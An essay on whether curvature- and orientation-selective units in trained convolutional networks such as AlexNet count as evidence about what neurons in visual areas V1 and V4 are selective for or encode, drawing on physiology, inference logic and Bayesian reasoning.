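# Whether selective units in convolutional neural networks are evidence that biological neurons are selective

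## Selective neurons, selective units and how each is measured

A neuron in the visual cortex is selective if it consistently responds more to some images than to others. For example, one neuron fires rapidly when an upright line appears at a certain place in view but not when the line is horizontal, and another fires for faces. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are artificial networks trained to name the objects in photographs, have computing elements called units that behave similarly. Each unit gives one number for each image, and many units give high numbers only for a particular feature, such as edges, curves, wheels or the tops of dogs' heads.

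Some of these units look much like neurons that physiologists had already recorded in animals. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, raised the possibility that the selectivity of single units "will become a guide for understanding sensory cortex". Their value as a guide depends partly on what researchers measure in networks and in animals, and these measurements differ more than readers might expect from the shared word "selective".

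### Finding what a neuron responds to

An electrophysiologist lowers a fine metal electrode into the cortex until it picks up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single neuron. The electrophysiologist then shows the animal a series of images, called the stimulus set, and counts the spikes that follow each one.

The textbook example of a selective neuron is one that responds to oriented edges. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, shone small spots of light into the eyes of anaesthetised cats and marked where a spot raised a neuron's firing and where it lowered it. These places make up the neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can change its response. One neuron responded weakly to a round spot in the centre of its field and not at all to a large spot that covered the whole field. A slit of light one degree wide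 and eight degrees long, placed over the centre, made it respond strongly when vertical but had no effect when horizontal.

The map of the receptive field explains why. Light excited this neuron along a vertical strip and inhibited it in the flanks on either side. A vertical slit of light covered the whole strip and none of the flanks, whereas a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancelled.

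This work was slow and took some luck. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from several hundred neurons but based their account on 45, each of which they observed for two to nine hours. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the research, recounts that the cortical neurons did not respond at first to round spots. Then, in 1958, after hours on one neuron, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the neuron "went off like a machine gun". Experimenters can only find preferences among the stimuli they think to show, and that limit applies to every later study too.

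A map made with spots of light does not predict what every neuron will respond to. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classed 233 of 303 neurons as "simple", meaning that the map did predict their responses, and the other 70 as "complex". A complex neuron also has a preferred orientation, but it responds to a line in many places within its receptive field. For one complex neuron, only trial and error with many shapes found a stimulus that worked. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, reported both types in monkeys. When they rotated a line away from a complex neuron's best orientation, the neuron usually stopped responding long before the line was at a right angle to it.

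Plotting that decline gives a tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines as the neuron's average firing rate as a function of some property of the stimulus. Averaging is necessary because a neuron rarely gives the same response twice. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* describes recordings from cats in which some neurons fired in much the same way each time a five-second film clip played, and others did not. For the V1 neurons in Butts and Goldman's analysis, the variance of the spike count equals its mean, so a count that averages four spikes has a standard deviation of two, or half the mean. The total over 25 repetitions averages 100 spikes, with a standard deviation of ten, or a tenth of the mean.

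Researchers often reduce the finished curve to a single number. For orientation, one choice is the circular variance, which *Cortical recurrence supports resilience to sensory variance in the primary visual cortex* uses:

CV = 1 − |Σ R(θ) · exp(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

Here R(θ) is the response to a line at angle θ. The formula treats each response as an arrow of length R(θ) and adds the arrows up. Each arrow points at twice the angle of the line, because a line turned through 180 degrees is the same line. If the neuron fires to only one orientation, CV is 0. If it fires equally to all of them, the arrows cancel and CV is 1. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes a second to an upright line, two to a flat one and four to each diagonal. The diagonal arrows cancel, and the upright and flat arrows point in opposite directions, so the sum has length 10 − 2 = 8. The responses total 20, so CV is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

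Recording is much faster now. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used probes that record many neurons at once and showed monkeys between 7,500 and 15,000 different images in a session. They also found that many neurons fire at a steady rate even to a blank grey screen, and that often one feature raises such a neuron's rate and a quite different one lowers it. The older way of describing a neuron, by the stimulus that excites it most, leaves out the second feature.

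### The areas from V1 to IT

Hubel and Wiesel worked in the striate cortex, or V1, the first cortical stage of vision. In monkeys, the pathway for recognising objects runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim (2020), in *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4*, review what is known of the earlier stages:

- V1 neurons respond to the orientation of lines and edges and to how coarse or fine a pattern is.
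- Many V2 neurons respond more to patches with the statistical structure of natural textures, such as a mass of leaves, than to patches without it.
- Many V4 neurons respond to a particular piece of an object's outline, for example a sharp point at the upper right, a preference that physiologists summarise with a model of boundary curvature.

IT neurons respond to more complex shapes and whole objects, faces among them, and groups of them distinguish animate things from inanimate ones.

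None of these descriptions is exclusive, since V4 responses also depend on colour, texture and depth. In *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) compared responses to natural-looking textures with responses to matched noise. They found a larger preference for texture in V4 than in V2, although V2 is supposed to specialise in texture. The average gap between the two responses, in units of their spread, was 0.50 in V4, 0.15 in V2 and close to zero in V1. Signals also travel backwards along the pathway, from V4 to V1 and V2, and V4 has strong connections with 21 areas in all.

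### What a unit computes

CNNs descend from this physiology. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces them to a 1980 model by Kunihiko Fukushima, which alternated layers modelled on simple cells with layers modelled on complex cells. Modern CNNs became popular in 2012 with AlexNet, an eight-layer network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories far better than its rivals. Many of the comparisons with neurons use AlexNet, although it is old by the standards of computer vision, and Pospisil and colleagues describe its steps clearly.

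The input image is a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A unit in the first layer receives a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 values. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a constant called the bias. The set of weights is the unit's filter. If the weights are positive on the left half of the patch and negative on the right, the sum is large for a vertical edge with the lighter side on the left, and close to zero for a uniform grey patch.

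Rectification follows: any negative result becomes zero. With x for the pixel values, w for the weights and b for the bias, the unit's response is

r = max(0, Σ w·x − b)

AlexNet applies each filter every four pixels, and the results form a 55 by 55 grid called a feature map. The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps. Pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood of a map, so a small shift of the edge changes the output less. The filters parallel Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and pooling parallels their complex cells. The network also scales each value down when neighbouring filters respond strongly.

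Each of the next four convolutional layers does the same to the maps of the layer before it. Receptive fields grow from 11 pixels across in the first layer to up to 163 in the fifth. The last three layers have no spatial grid, and each of their units takes input from every unit in the layer before. The final layer has one unit for each category.

The weights start as random numbers. During training, the network receives labeled photographs, and a procedure compares its output with the correct answer (one for the right category, zero for the rest) and adjusts each of about 61 million weights slightly to reduce the error. Training uses no brain recordings, and nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to. Even so, many first-layer filters end up tuned to orientation and to how coarse or fine a pattern is, much as V1 neurons are.

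### Giving a unit the physiologist's test

A unit responds to any image of the right size, so a researcher can show it the same stimuli that a monkey saw. Pospisil and colleagues took 51 simple closed shapes from an earlier study of V4, at up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images. They drew each shape in white on black, ran the images through AlexNet and recorded the units' responses.

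Even a transfer this direct involves choices about stimuli and units. The physiologists had scaled the shapes to each monkey neuron's receptive field, but in the network all shapes had one standard size, 32 pixels for the largest circle. This was too big for first-layer units, so those dropped out of the analysis. Another 13% of units gave zero to every shape, and 7% responded to just one image. Pospisil and colleagues set aside units whose responses were sparser or less sparse than any in their V4 sample, so they compared only a selected group of units with neurons.

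Units are easier to study than neurons in some ways. A unit has no noise, so it always gives the same number for the same image, and each image needs to be shown only once. A fair comparison has to allow for the noise in neurons, which makes their tuning look less orderly than it is. Most units are also copies of others, because each convolutional filter repeats across the image. AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units but only 22,096 distinct ones, so it is enough to test the unit at the centre of each filter's map.

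The copying can mislead, though, because "translation invariance" has two meanings. *Learning to Play* (2026), a machine learning textbook, uses the term for a network's ability to detect a feature wherever it appears, which repeated filters give to the map as a whole. Physiologists use it when they test whether a single neuron keeps its preferences as the stimulus moves within its receptive field. Repeating a filter does not guarantee that any single unit will do this.

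Researchers can also test any unit on a million or more images, whereas a good recording session with neurons allows 15,000. To test neurons on a similar number, Karantzas and colleagues had to train a model on each neuron's recorded responses and then run 1.2 million images through the model. The results are predictions and are only as accurate as the model, which met the researchers' standard of accuracy for 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons.

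Other differences make it harder to apply findings from the network to the brain. A standard CNN has no spikes, no feedback from later layers and no connections within a layer. Lindsay suggests that such a network is best compared with the first moments of visual processing, before signals in the brain have had time to circulate. A single unit can also excite some of its targets and inhibit others, whereas the cortex has separate types of neuron for excitation and inhibition, and the connections between areas come mostly from the excitatory type. A CNN also uses the same weights at every position in the image, but the cortex does not copy weights from place to place. Neurons tuned to a given orientation occur all over V1, and each must have acquired its tuning through its own development or experience.

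*Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN* (2025) added lateral connections, a biological feature that standard CNNs lack, and obtained sparse responses of a kind known from the cortex, but the shared weights made the connections themselves harder to interpret. Lindsay thinks missing biological detail makes a model abstract but doesn't disqualify it. That seems right, but an abstract model may reproduce a neuron's preference and still misrepresent how that preference arises.

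### Selectivity, encoding and good models

People tend to conflate three claims when they discuss a unit that resembles a neuron. The first is that neurons in some brain area are selective for a feature. The second is that these neurons encode the feature, meaning they carry information about it in a form that later stages use. The third is that the network is a good model of that area.

A tuning curve is direct evidence of selectivity, at least for the stimuli tested. It is weaker evidence of encoding, even of which stimulus a neuron encodes best. Butts and Goldman calculated how much a neuron's response reveals about each stimulus and found that the stimulus at the peak of the curve is the best encoded only when responses are noisy. With little noise, the best-encoded stimuli in their example lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, on the slopes, where a small change in the stimulus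 makes a large change in firing. Groups of neurons with similar tuning can also carry different amounts of usable information. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, found that orientation selectivity hardly varied with depth in the cortex, but they could decode a line's orientation best from the neurons in layer 4C.

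Another problem is that most neurons respond to several things at once. In Lee and colleagues' recordings from V4, both natural texture and higher contrast raised the response, so a strong response at one site could have come from either. Because preferences varied across sites, a simple weighted sum of the responses at 32 sites could pick out texture regardless of contrast. Even if a researcher can extract information from neurons, though, the brain may not. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who review methods for studying brains and networks side by side, point out that researchers must also interfere with the neurons and see what changes to establish that the animal needs that information for its task.

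Researchers usually use whole layers to judge whether a network is a good model of a brain area, which is a separate question from whether its units are selective. They show the same images to the network and the animal, fit a weighted sum of many units to each neuron's responses, and test the prediction on new images. A layer can predict these responses well even if none of its units behaves like any single neuron. A network can also contain a few units that closely match certain neurons, yet predict the area as a whole rather poorly.

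A unit that responds to curves, in a network that has only processed photographs, establishes a fact about that network. Whether it is evidence about biological neurons may depend on whether the claim is about what they are selective for or what they encode. The unit might prove such a claim, make it somewhat more likely, or just suggest which stimuli a physiologist could try next.

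## Why a selective unit cannot prove what a neuron encodes, and what it can show

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in AlexNet that gives high numbers to curved outlines and low numbers to straight ones, and concludes that neurons in V4 encode curvature. The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the finding:

1. The unit and the neuron belong to different systems, one a computer program and the other an animal's brain.
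2. Different systems can produce the same output by different means. A network and a monkey could both tell dogs from cats without sharing any of the steps in between.
3. So the unit could be selective for curvature even if no V4 neuron were, and a fact about the unit does not entail the matching fact about the neuron.

People who use networks to study the brain accept that the two systems differ. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site: "They're completely different. One is a computer program". Different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and both tell the time, though one runs on cogs and the other on a microchip. Opening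 the digital clock would not show how the mechanical one works.

Because AlexNet's training used no brain recordings, it would have produced the same curvature unit whatever V4 neurons did.

A selective unit could still be informative about neurons, because a network and a visual cortex both have to cope with the structure of natural images, which might push them towards similar solutions. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex*, a review of work on visual neurons, reasons this way about shape. It says that the appearance of curvature selectivity in trained networks "reinforces the notion that neural circuits are optimized" for the natural environment. Recordings made with natural images as stimuli had already shown that V4 neurons were selective for curved contours and V1 neurons for straight ones, so the images themselves had not created the preference for curves. The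 review used the network result to support an explanation of this selectivity, which physiologists had already measured.

### Guest and Martin on a hidden fallacy

Guest and Martin examine how researchers argue from networks to brains, and they write the arguments out in formal logic. Many seem to have the form that logicians call modus ponens: if P then Q; P is true; therefore Q is true. Generalising from the wording of published papers, Guest and Martin arrive at this version:

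- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings, then the model does what humans do.
- This model correlates with them.
- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Many things correlate with brain recordings without doing what brains do. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary demonstration that the activity of mouse neurons correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency. They think researchers can assume only the reverse, that if a model does what humans do, then it correlates with human data. Given that premise, an observed correlation does not prove that the model does what humans do. Concluding that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed the street.

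Guest and Martin also argue that researchers don't really believe the false premise, because they don't accept what follows from it when a model fails. By modus tollens, "if P then Q" and "not Q" together imply "not P". Their example is adversarial images, in which changes too slight for a person to notice make a network label a panda as a gibbon. A researcher might claim that any network that classifies ordinary photographs as a human does will also resist such images. When a network fails to resist them, that researcher would have to conclude that it doesn't classify ordinary photographs as a human does. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism.

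That is inconsistent, and the correlation and the later failure together show that the "if" premise is false. Modus tollens isn't quite the right remedy, because a researcher who has measured a correlation can't infer from a later failure that the correlation was never there. Likewise, if a unit matched V4 neurons on simple white shapes but not on photographs, the match on shapes would still be real, but it would not guarantee a wider match.

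One objection is that scientists reason inductively, from evidence to probable conclusions, so it is unfair to judge their arguments by the rules of deduction. Guest and Martin largely agree, writing in a footnote that they "do not advocate applying deductive inference rules to problems of induction". They say they used logic because that is how they interpret the arguments in the literature. They also note that inference to the best explanation, a respectable kind of reasoning, has the same form as affirming the consequent. They accept that saying the brain "may" resemble the model is a probabilistic claim, but warn that such wording can still lead readers into the fallacy.

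So the charge of fallacy applies to papers that treat a match as proof. It is hard to tell from short quotations how many do. For example, Guest and Martin analyse a phrase that describes networks as "a suitable computational basis" for visual processing in the brain. This could mean that networks and the brain use the same mechanisms, or only that networks are a sensible place to start.

I find a different part of their paper more useful, where they ask what entitles anyone to a particular induction.

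The philosopher John Norton compares two cases. If one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, we can infer that all samples will, because an element is uniform. We can't infer the same about wax, because "wax" covers various substances. The two arguments have the same form, and only facts about elements and wax make one good and the other bad. It is a bad argument of another kind to say that digital clocks need winding because clockwork clocks do and both show the time. Anyone who argues from a unit to a neuron needs some fact about networks and brains that supports the inference, as uniformity does for elements.

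### How far a unit raises the probability

Even without proof, a unit may make a claim about neurons more probable. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let H be the hypothesis that V4 neurons have a certain tuning, and E the finding that a trained network contains a unit with that tuning. In terms of odds, the rule is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the finding. The first bracket is the odds before the finding, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

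Here is an example with invented numbers. Before anyone looks at the network, the probability that the neurons have the tuning is 0.5, or odds of 1. The probability of finding the unit is 0.9 if the neurons have the tuning and 0.6 if they don't, since a network might develop such a unit for reasons unrelated to the neurons' tuning. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

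Now suppose a physiologist records from the neurons instead. The recording shows the tuning with probability 0.9 if it is there and 0.1 if it isn't. The ratio is 9, so the probability that the neurons have the tuning rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Both methods detect true tuning equally often in this example, but the recording is much better evidence because it seldom shows tuning that the neurons lack.

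If the two findings are independent given whether the neurons are selective, their likelihood ratios multiply to 13.5, for a probability of 0.93. A selective unit therefore adds little to a good recording, which weakens the suggestion that a match with a network helps to validate the recording.

With the same numbers, a failed search would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.2, because the probability of not finding the unit is 0.1 if the neurons have the tuning and 0.4 if they don't, a ratio of 0.25. In this example, a failed search would count for more than a successful one. This supports a milder form of Guest and Martin's complaint, that researchers who count matches as evidence for a claim must also count misses against it.

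Finding a selective unit supports the claim that a neuron encodes a feature less than it supports the claim that the neuron is selective for it. Suppose that a neuron with the tuning has a 0.5 chance of encoding the feature, and that a neuron without it has no chance. The probability of encoding starts at 0.25. Finding the unit raises it to 0.3, and even the recording raises it only to 0.45, because neither finding is evidence about what later stages do with the signal.

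### What happens when researchers search thousands of units

The probability of finding a matching unit depends heavily on how many units the researcher tests. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) calls the ability to analyse every unit a key advantage of artificial networks, and recommends doing so. This exhaustive search is a sound way to describe a network, but it causes problems when the researcher treats the existence of a match somewhere in the network as evidence about the brain.

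Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit has a probability p of matching, where p is 0.002 if neurons have the tuning and 0.001 if they don't. If the units are independent, the probability of at least one match among N units is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Units tested | At least one match if neurons have the tuning | At least one match if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the tuning, starting from 0.5 |
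|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

AlexNet has 22,096 distinct units. Under these assumptions, a match is almost certain no matter what the neurons are like, so we learn nothing about them by finding one.

The number of matches would be more informative. In this example, a full search of AlexNet would yield about 44 matching units on average if neurons have the tuning and about 22 if they don't. But a researcher would need to know both rates to use that difference, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn how common such units would be if neurons lacked the tuning. A more practical precaution is to choose the unit with one set of images and test it with another, which at least removes matches that depend on a lucky choice of images.

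### Whether a hard task forces similar solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that networks can explain how the brain sees. They start from a standard proposed by other philosophers: a model explains a mechanism if its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Networks seem to fail this standard because their units don't spike and differ from cells in many other ways. Cao and Yamins reply that physiologists also leave out details. For example, physiologists discard the exact timing of a neuron's spikes when they average them over repeated trials.

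They propose two tests for whether a model has left out too much. First, the model must run, meaning it can take new images and perform the task. Second, researchers must be able to map it to an animal's brain with the same kind of mapping that relates one animal's brain to another's.

Cao and Yamins think it is "almost certainly too strict" to expect each neuron in one monkey's V4 or IT to have a counterpart in another monkey's, because experience shapes these neurons. Researchers usually compare two animals by predicting each neuron in one from a weighted sum of many neurons in the other. A network layer should meet the same standard, so its units don't have to match neurons one to one either.

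However, a weighted sum of units can predict a neuron's responses perfectly even when the units and the neuron differ greatly in selectivity. Suppose a layer has two units: A gives 1 to curves and 0 to corners, and B gives 0 to curves and 1 to corners. Suppose also that one neuron responds as A + B and another as A + 2B, so weighted sums of the units predict both perfectly. The units can also be computed from the neurons. For example, doubling the first neuron's response and subtracting the second's gives A. But unit A prefers curves, while the first neuron has no preference and the second prefers corners. A researcher who inferred a curve-selective neuron from unit A would therefore be wrong, even though the neurons jointly carry all the information about curves that the units do.

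Cao and Yamins acknowledge in a footnote that IT reliably contains many face-selective neurons, and that a weighted sum need not preserve how common they are. They conclude that the right mapping must be somewhat stricter than a weighted sum but looser than one-to-one pairing. They think matching single units to single neurons may be possible in V1. Their defence therefore supports using a layer as a model of a brain area much better than it supports drawing conclusions about V4 neurons from one unit in a middle layer.

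Cao and Yamins also don't think that accurate prediction is enough. They discuss a seven-layer network that was trained to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and did so well. Its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell, so they don't count it as a model of the cell's mechanism. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* similarly argues that anyone who uses a network to explain the brain must at least show that the network's operations relate to the brain's, because otherwise they have only replaced one black box with another.

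In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins offer a justification for arguing from networks to brains, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it, and so the more alike those systems are likely to be. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories. Fins are a biological parallel, since they evolved separately in several lineages and resemble one another in the ways that matter for swimming.

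This is a serious reply to the clock example. Showing the time is an easy task that many different mechanisms can do, so similar clock faces are weak evidence of similar mechanisms. Recognising objects from any angle and in any light may constrain the mechanism much more.

A harder task has fewer solutions, but there could still be a great many, and these might share the same general form of processing while differing in which stimuli their single units respond to most strongly. Cao and Yamins "do not claim that there is a unique solution to any task". They also describe evolutionary histories in which a network that performs the task need not look like the brain. For example, several quite different visual systems might have been able to do the task, and only one happened to evolve.

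Cao and Yamins argue that the visual system is not like this, citing how well networks predict neural recordings. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ronald Giere, the discovery of the structure of DNA. A particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph was very likely if the proposed structure was right and unlikely if the structure was quite different, so the likelihood ratio was large. They claim that predicting the responses of neurons in V1, V4 and IT to new images is difficult in the same way, because there are vastly more ways to get the responses wrong than right.

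Several comparisons support the claim. The matching layer of a trained network predicted the neurons' responses better than networks not trained on the task, shallower networks, layers corresponding to other brain areas, and models with perfect information about each object's category. These comparisons help show how probable a good prediction would be if the network and the brain were not alike. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the part researchers most often leave out.

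The comparisons concern whole layers, and their strength does not carry over to a single unit. A model has to be right about many things to predict how hundreds of neurons respond to thousands of new images, but a researcher can find a curvature unit if just one of 22,096 units responds selectively to curvature.

In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) recommend starting from known characteristics of human perception and the brain, then testing whether networks optimised for a particular task develop them too. If they do, the demands of the task may explain why the brain has those characteristics. For example, a researcher could ask why V4 neurons are tuned to curvature, and the answer might be that recognising objects in photographs favours such tuning. But the researcher must already know that the neurons have this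 tuning. The approach starts from recordings or behaviour, which a unit in a network can't supply.

### Units as a source of hypotheses

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a more modest proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what networks do from their internal computations. Hu and colleagues hold that a mechanism found in a model is "first, a source of hypotheses" about the world outside it, because the model may use different computations from those that generated its training data. To find out whether the mechanism also exists outside the model, researchers need independent evidence, such as new measurements or experiments that intervene in the system being studied.

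Hu and colleagues mainly consider models trained on data from the subject under study. Image-trained networks are further removed from the brain, because they learn from photographs and labels rather than from data produced by neurons. A curvature unit is therefore more direct evidence that curvature helps to sort photographs than that anything in V4 responds to curvature.

They also list gaps that researchers have to close to get from noticing a selective component to explaining a mechanism, with several examples from neuroscience. One gap concerns whether single neurons are the right thing to study. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, researchers could still decode information about an animal's task from the population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. Another gap is between information that is present in the brain and information that the brain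 uses. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise it.

Intervening in the brain can help show what a neuron does, but it does not always settle the question. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Experiments on face-selective neurons likewise established that these neurons contribute to the perception of faces, but not what they compute.

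A hypothesis can be useful to a physiologist even when the evidence for it is poor. Hubel and Wiesel found an effective stimulus partly by accident, and a search through a network could turn up stimuli that nobody had thought to show. Suppose a hypothesis found this way has only a 0.05 chance of being right. One positive recording with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises this to 0.32, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.81. Nearly all of the support comes from the recordings, but the physiologist might never have made them without the unit.

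Physiologists have to avoid the problem that weakened the search through the network, which was picking the best match from a large number. If they test a thousand neurons with the suggested stimulus and report only the one that responds like the unit, the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1. Reporting how many neurons were tested and how many responded lets readers judge how surprising the match is.

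## Curvature: AlexNet units compared with V4 neurons

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, measured curvature tuning by recording V4 neurons in two rhesus monkeys while the animals viewed simple closed shapes. Pospisil and colleagues, who already knew how these neurons behaved, later showed the same shapes to AlexNet to find out whether a network trained only on photographs would contain units that behave the same way.

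### What the neurons responded to

Pasupathy and Connor built their shapes by joining convex (outward-bulging) pieces of outline to concave (inward-curving) ones. They showed each shape for half a second, and for most neurons they showed the whole set five times. They counted 366 stimuli, of which Pospisil and colleagues treat 362 as distinct.

Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 V4 neurons, kept 222 that responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars in preliminary tests, and completed at least three runs of the full stimulus set with 109. They often passed over neurons that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. The 109 are a sample of V4 neurons that respond to complex shapes, so they don't show how common curvature tuning is in V4 as a whole.

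None of the 109 neurons responded to just one kind of overall shape. One neuron fired at up to 38 spikes a second for crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged figures, as long as the shape had a sharp point at the lower left. It responded moderately to a rounder bulge in the same place, and weakly to a broad curve or a concavity there.

To capture this pattern, Pasupathy and Connor devised what researchers now call the angular position and curvature (APC) model. It treats a shape as a list of boundary pieces and gives each piece two numbers. The curvature, c, runs from −1 for a sharp notch, through 0 for a straight edge, to 1 for a sharp point. The angular position, a, is the direction of the piece from the centre of the shape, with 0 degrees at the right and 90 degrees at the top. The predicted response is

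R = k · max [ exp(−(c − C)² / 2s²) × exp(−(a − A)² / 2t²) ]

Each exponential is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The one for curvature peaks at the neuron's preferred curvature C and has width s, and the one for position peaks at its preferred angle A and has width t. Because the model multiplies them, a piece of outline must have roughly the right curvature and be in roughly the right place to produce a large response. The model takes the maximum over all the pieces of the shape, so the response depends only on the best-matching piece, and k scales the result to the neuron's firing rate.

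The formula also works for units. For Conv2-113, a unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer, the best fit has C = 0.9, s = 0.39, A = 134° and t = 22°, which means the unit prefers a sharp point at the upper left. The model predicts a response of 0.97k to a shape with such a point (c = 1, a = 135°), but only 0.13k if the point is at the top. For a broad curve (c = 0.2) at the upper left, it predicts 0.20k. A shape with both a point at the top and a broad curve at the upper left also gets 0.20k, the larger of the two values.

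The APC model starts from curvatures that a person has already measured, so it can't take a photograph as input, and it doesn't explain how a neuron gets from light on the retina to a preference for points. A unit in AlexNet computes its response from pixels. If some units had the same tuning as V4 neurons, physiologists would have a working model that they could run on any image and whose internal computations they could examine.

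### How well the model fits units

For each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried all 65,536 combinations of 16 values for each of the four tuning parameters and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses to the 362 shapes. Conv2-113 reached a correlation of 0.76. The best unit, FC7-3591 in the second-to-last layer, reached 0.78. Among the 109 neurons, the highest correlation was 0.80 and the median was 0.48.

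In every layer after the first, the median unit fitted the model somewhat better than the median neuron. After a correction for noise in the neurons, though, the median neuron fitted better than the median unit of any layer. The comparison also favored the neurons, because Pasupathy and Connor had picked ones likely to show shape tuning, whereas Pospisil and colleagues excluded units only for how sparsely they responded. The fits do establish that AlexNet's units cover nearly the whole range found in V4.

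To check whether a model with five adjustable numbers could fit almost any set of responses, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. The correlation was above 0.07 for 99% of units before shuffling and below 0.07 for 99% afterward.

They also tested an untrained copy of AlexNet, with the same layers but random weights. About 14% of its units had correlations with the curvature model above 0.5, which is higher than the median neuron's uncorrected 0.48. None reached the top of the range found in V4 or in the trained network. Training therefore matters more for the best fits than for ordinary ones, and a moderately good fit is little evidence that the network has learned anything that V4 also has.

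A unit and a neuron can both fit a curvature model very well and still respond differently. If each correlates at 0.76 with exactly the same model, the model accounts for 58% of the variance in each set of responses and leaves 42% unexplained. If the unexplained parts are uncorrelated, the unit and the neuron correlate with each other at 0.58. Depending on how those parts are related, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.

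### What happens when the shapes move

A V4 neuron tuned to a point at the upper left of a shape generally keeps that preference when the shape moves slightly within the neuron's receptive field. Pasupathy and Connor had checked this with only a few shapes per neuron, so Pospisil and colleagues used later recordings from 39 other V4 neurons, each tested with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions. One neuron's responses to 56 shapes at the centre of its receptive field had a correlation of 0.97 with its responses to the same shapes a sixth of the field's width away.

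In the network, they slid the shapes sideways in steps of two pixels. They summarised the results for each unit or neuron with a translation-invariance score:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, Cov is the covariance of two such lists, SD is the standard deviation of one, and both sums run over every pair of positions. With two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Suppose a unit gives 2, 4 and 6 to three shapes at the centre and 1, 2 and 3 to the same shapes further left. The responses have halved but the pattern is the same, so TI is 1. If the responses on the left were 3, 2 and 1, TI would be −1. With more than two positions, those where the unit responds strongly count for more than those where it barely responds.

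Conv2-113 scores 0.70, which is low for a supposed V4 neuron. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but it responded strongly to a different selection of shapes, so the correlation with its responses at the centre was close to zero. Most units in its layer behaved this way.

Scores rose steadily with depth, and only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had medians close to or above the V4 median. The untrained network scored far lower, although it has the same repeated filters and pooling. So the architecture alone doesn't give a single unit this kind of invariance. The invariance also requires the right weights, which AlexNet acquired by learning to classify photographs.

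FC7-3591 came closest to the best V4 values on both measures together, with a fit of 0.78 and a TI of 0.89, compared with 0.80 and 0.97 in V4. However, the two V4 values come from different sets of neurons, so the comparison doesn't show that any single neuron scores that highly on both.

### What the units respond to in photographs

Pospisil and colleagues then ran 50,000 photographs through the network and looked at the image patches that drove each of the most V4-like units to its highest and lowest responses. They used deconvolution to see which parts of each patch were responsible. This method traces a response back through the connections that contributed most to it.

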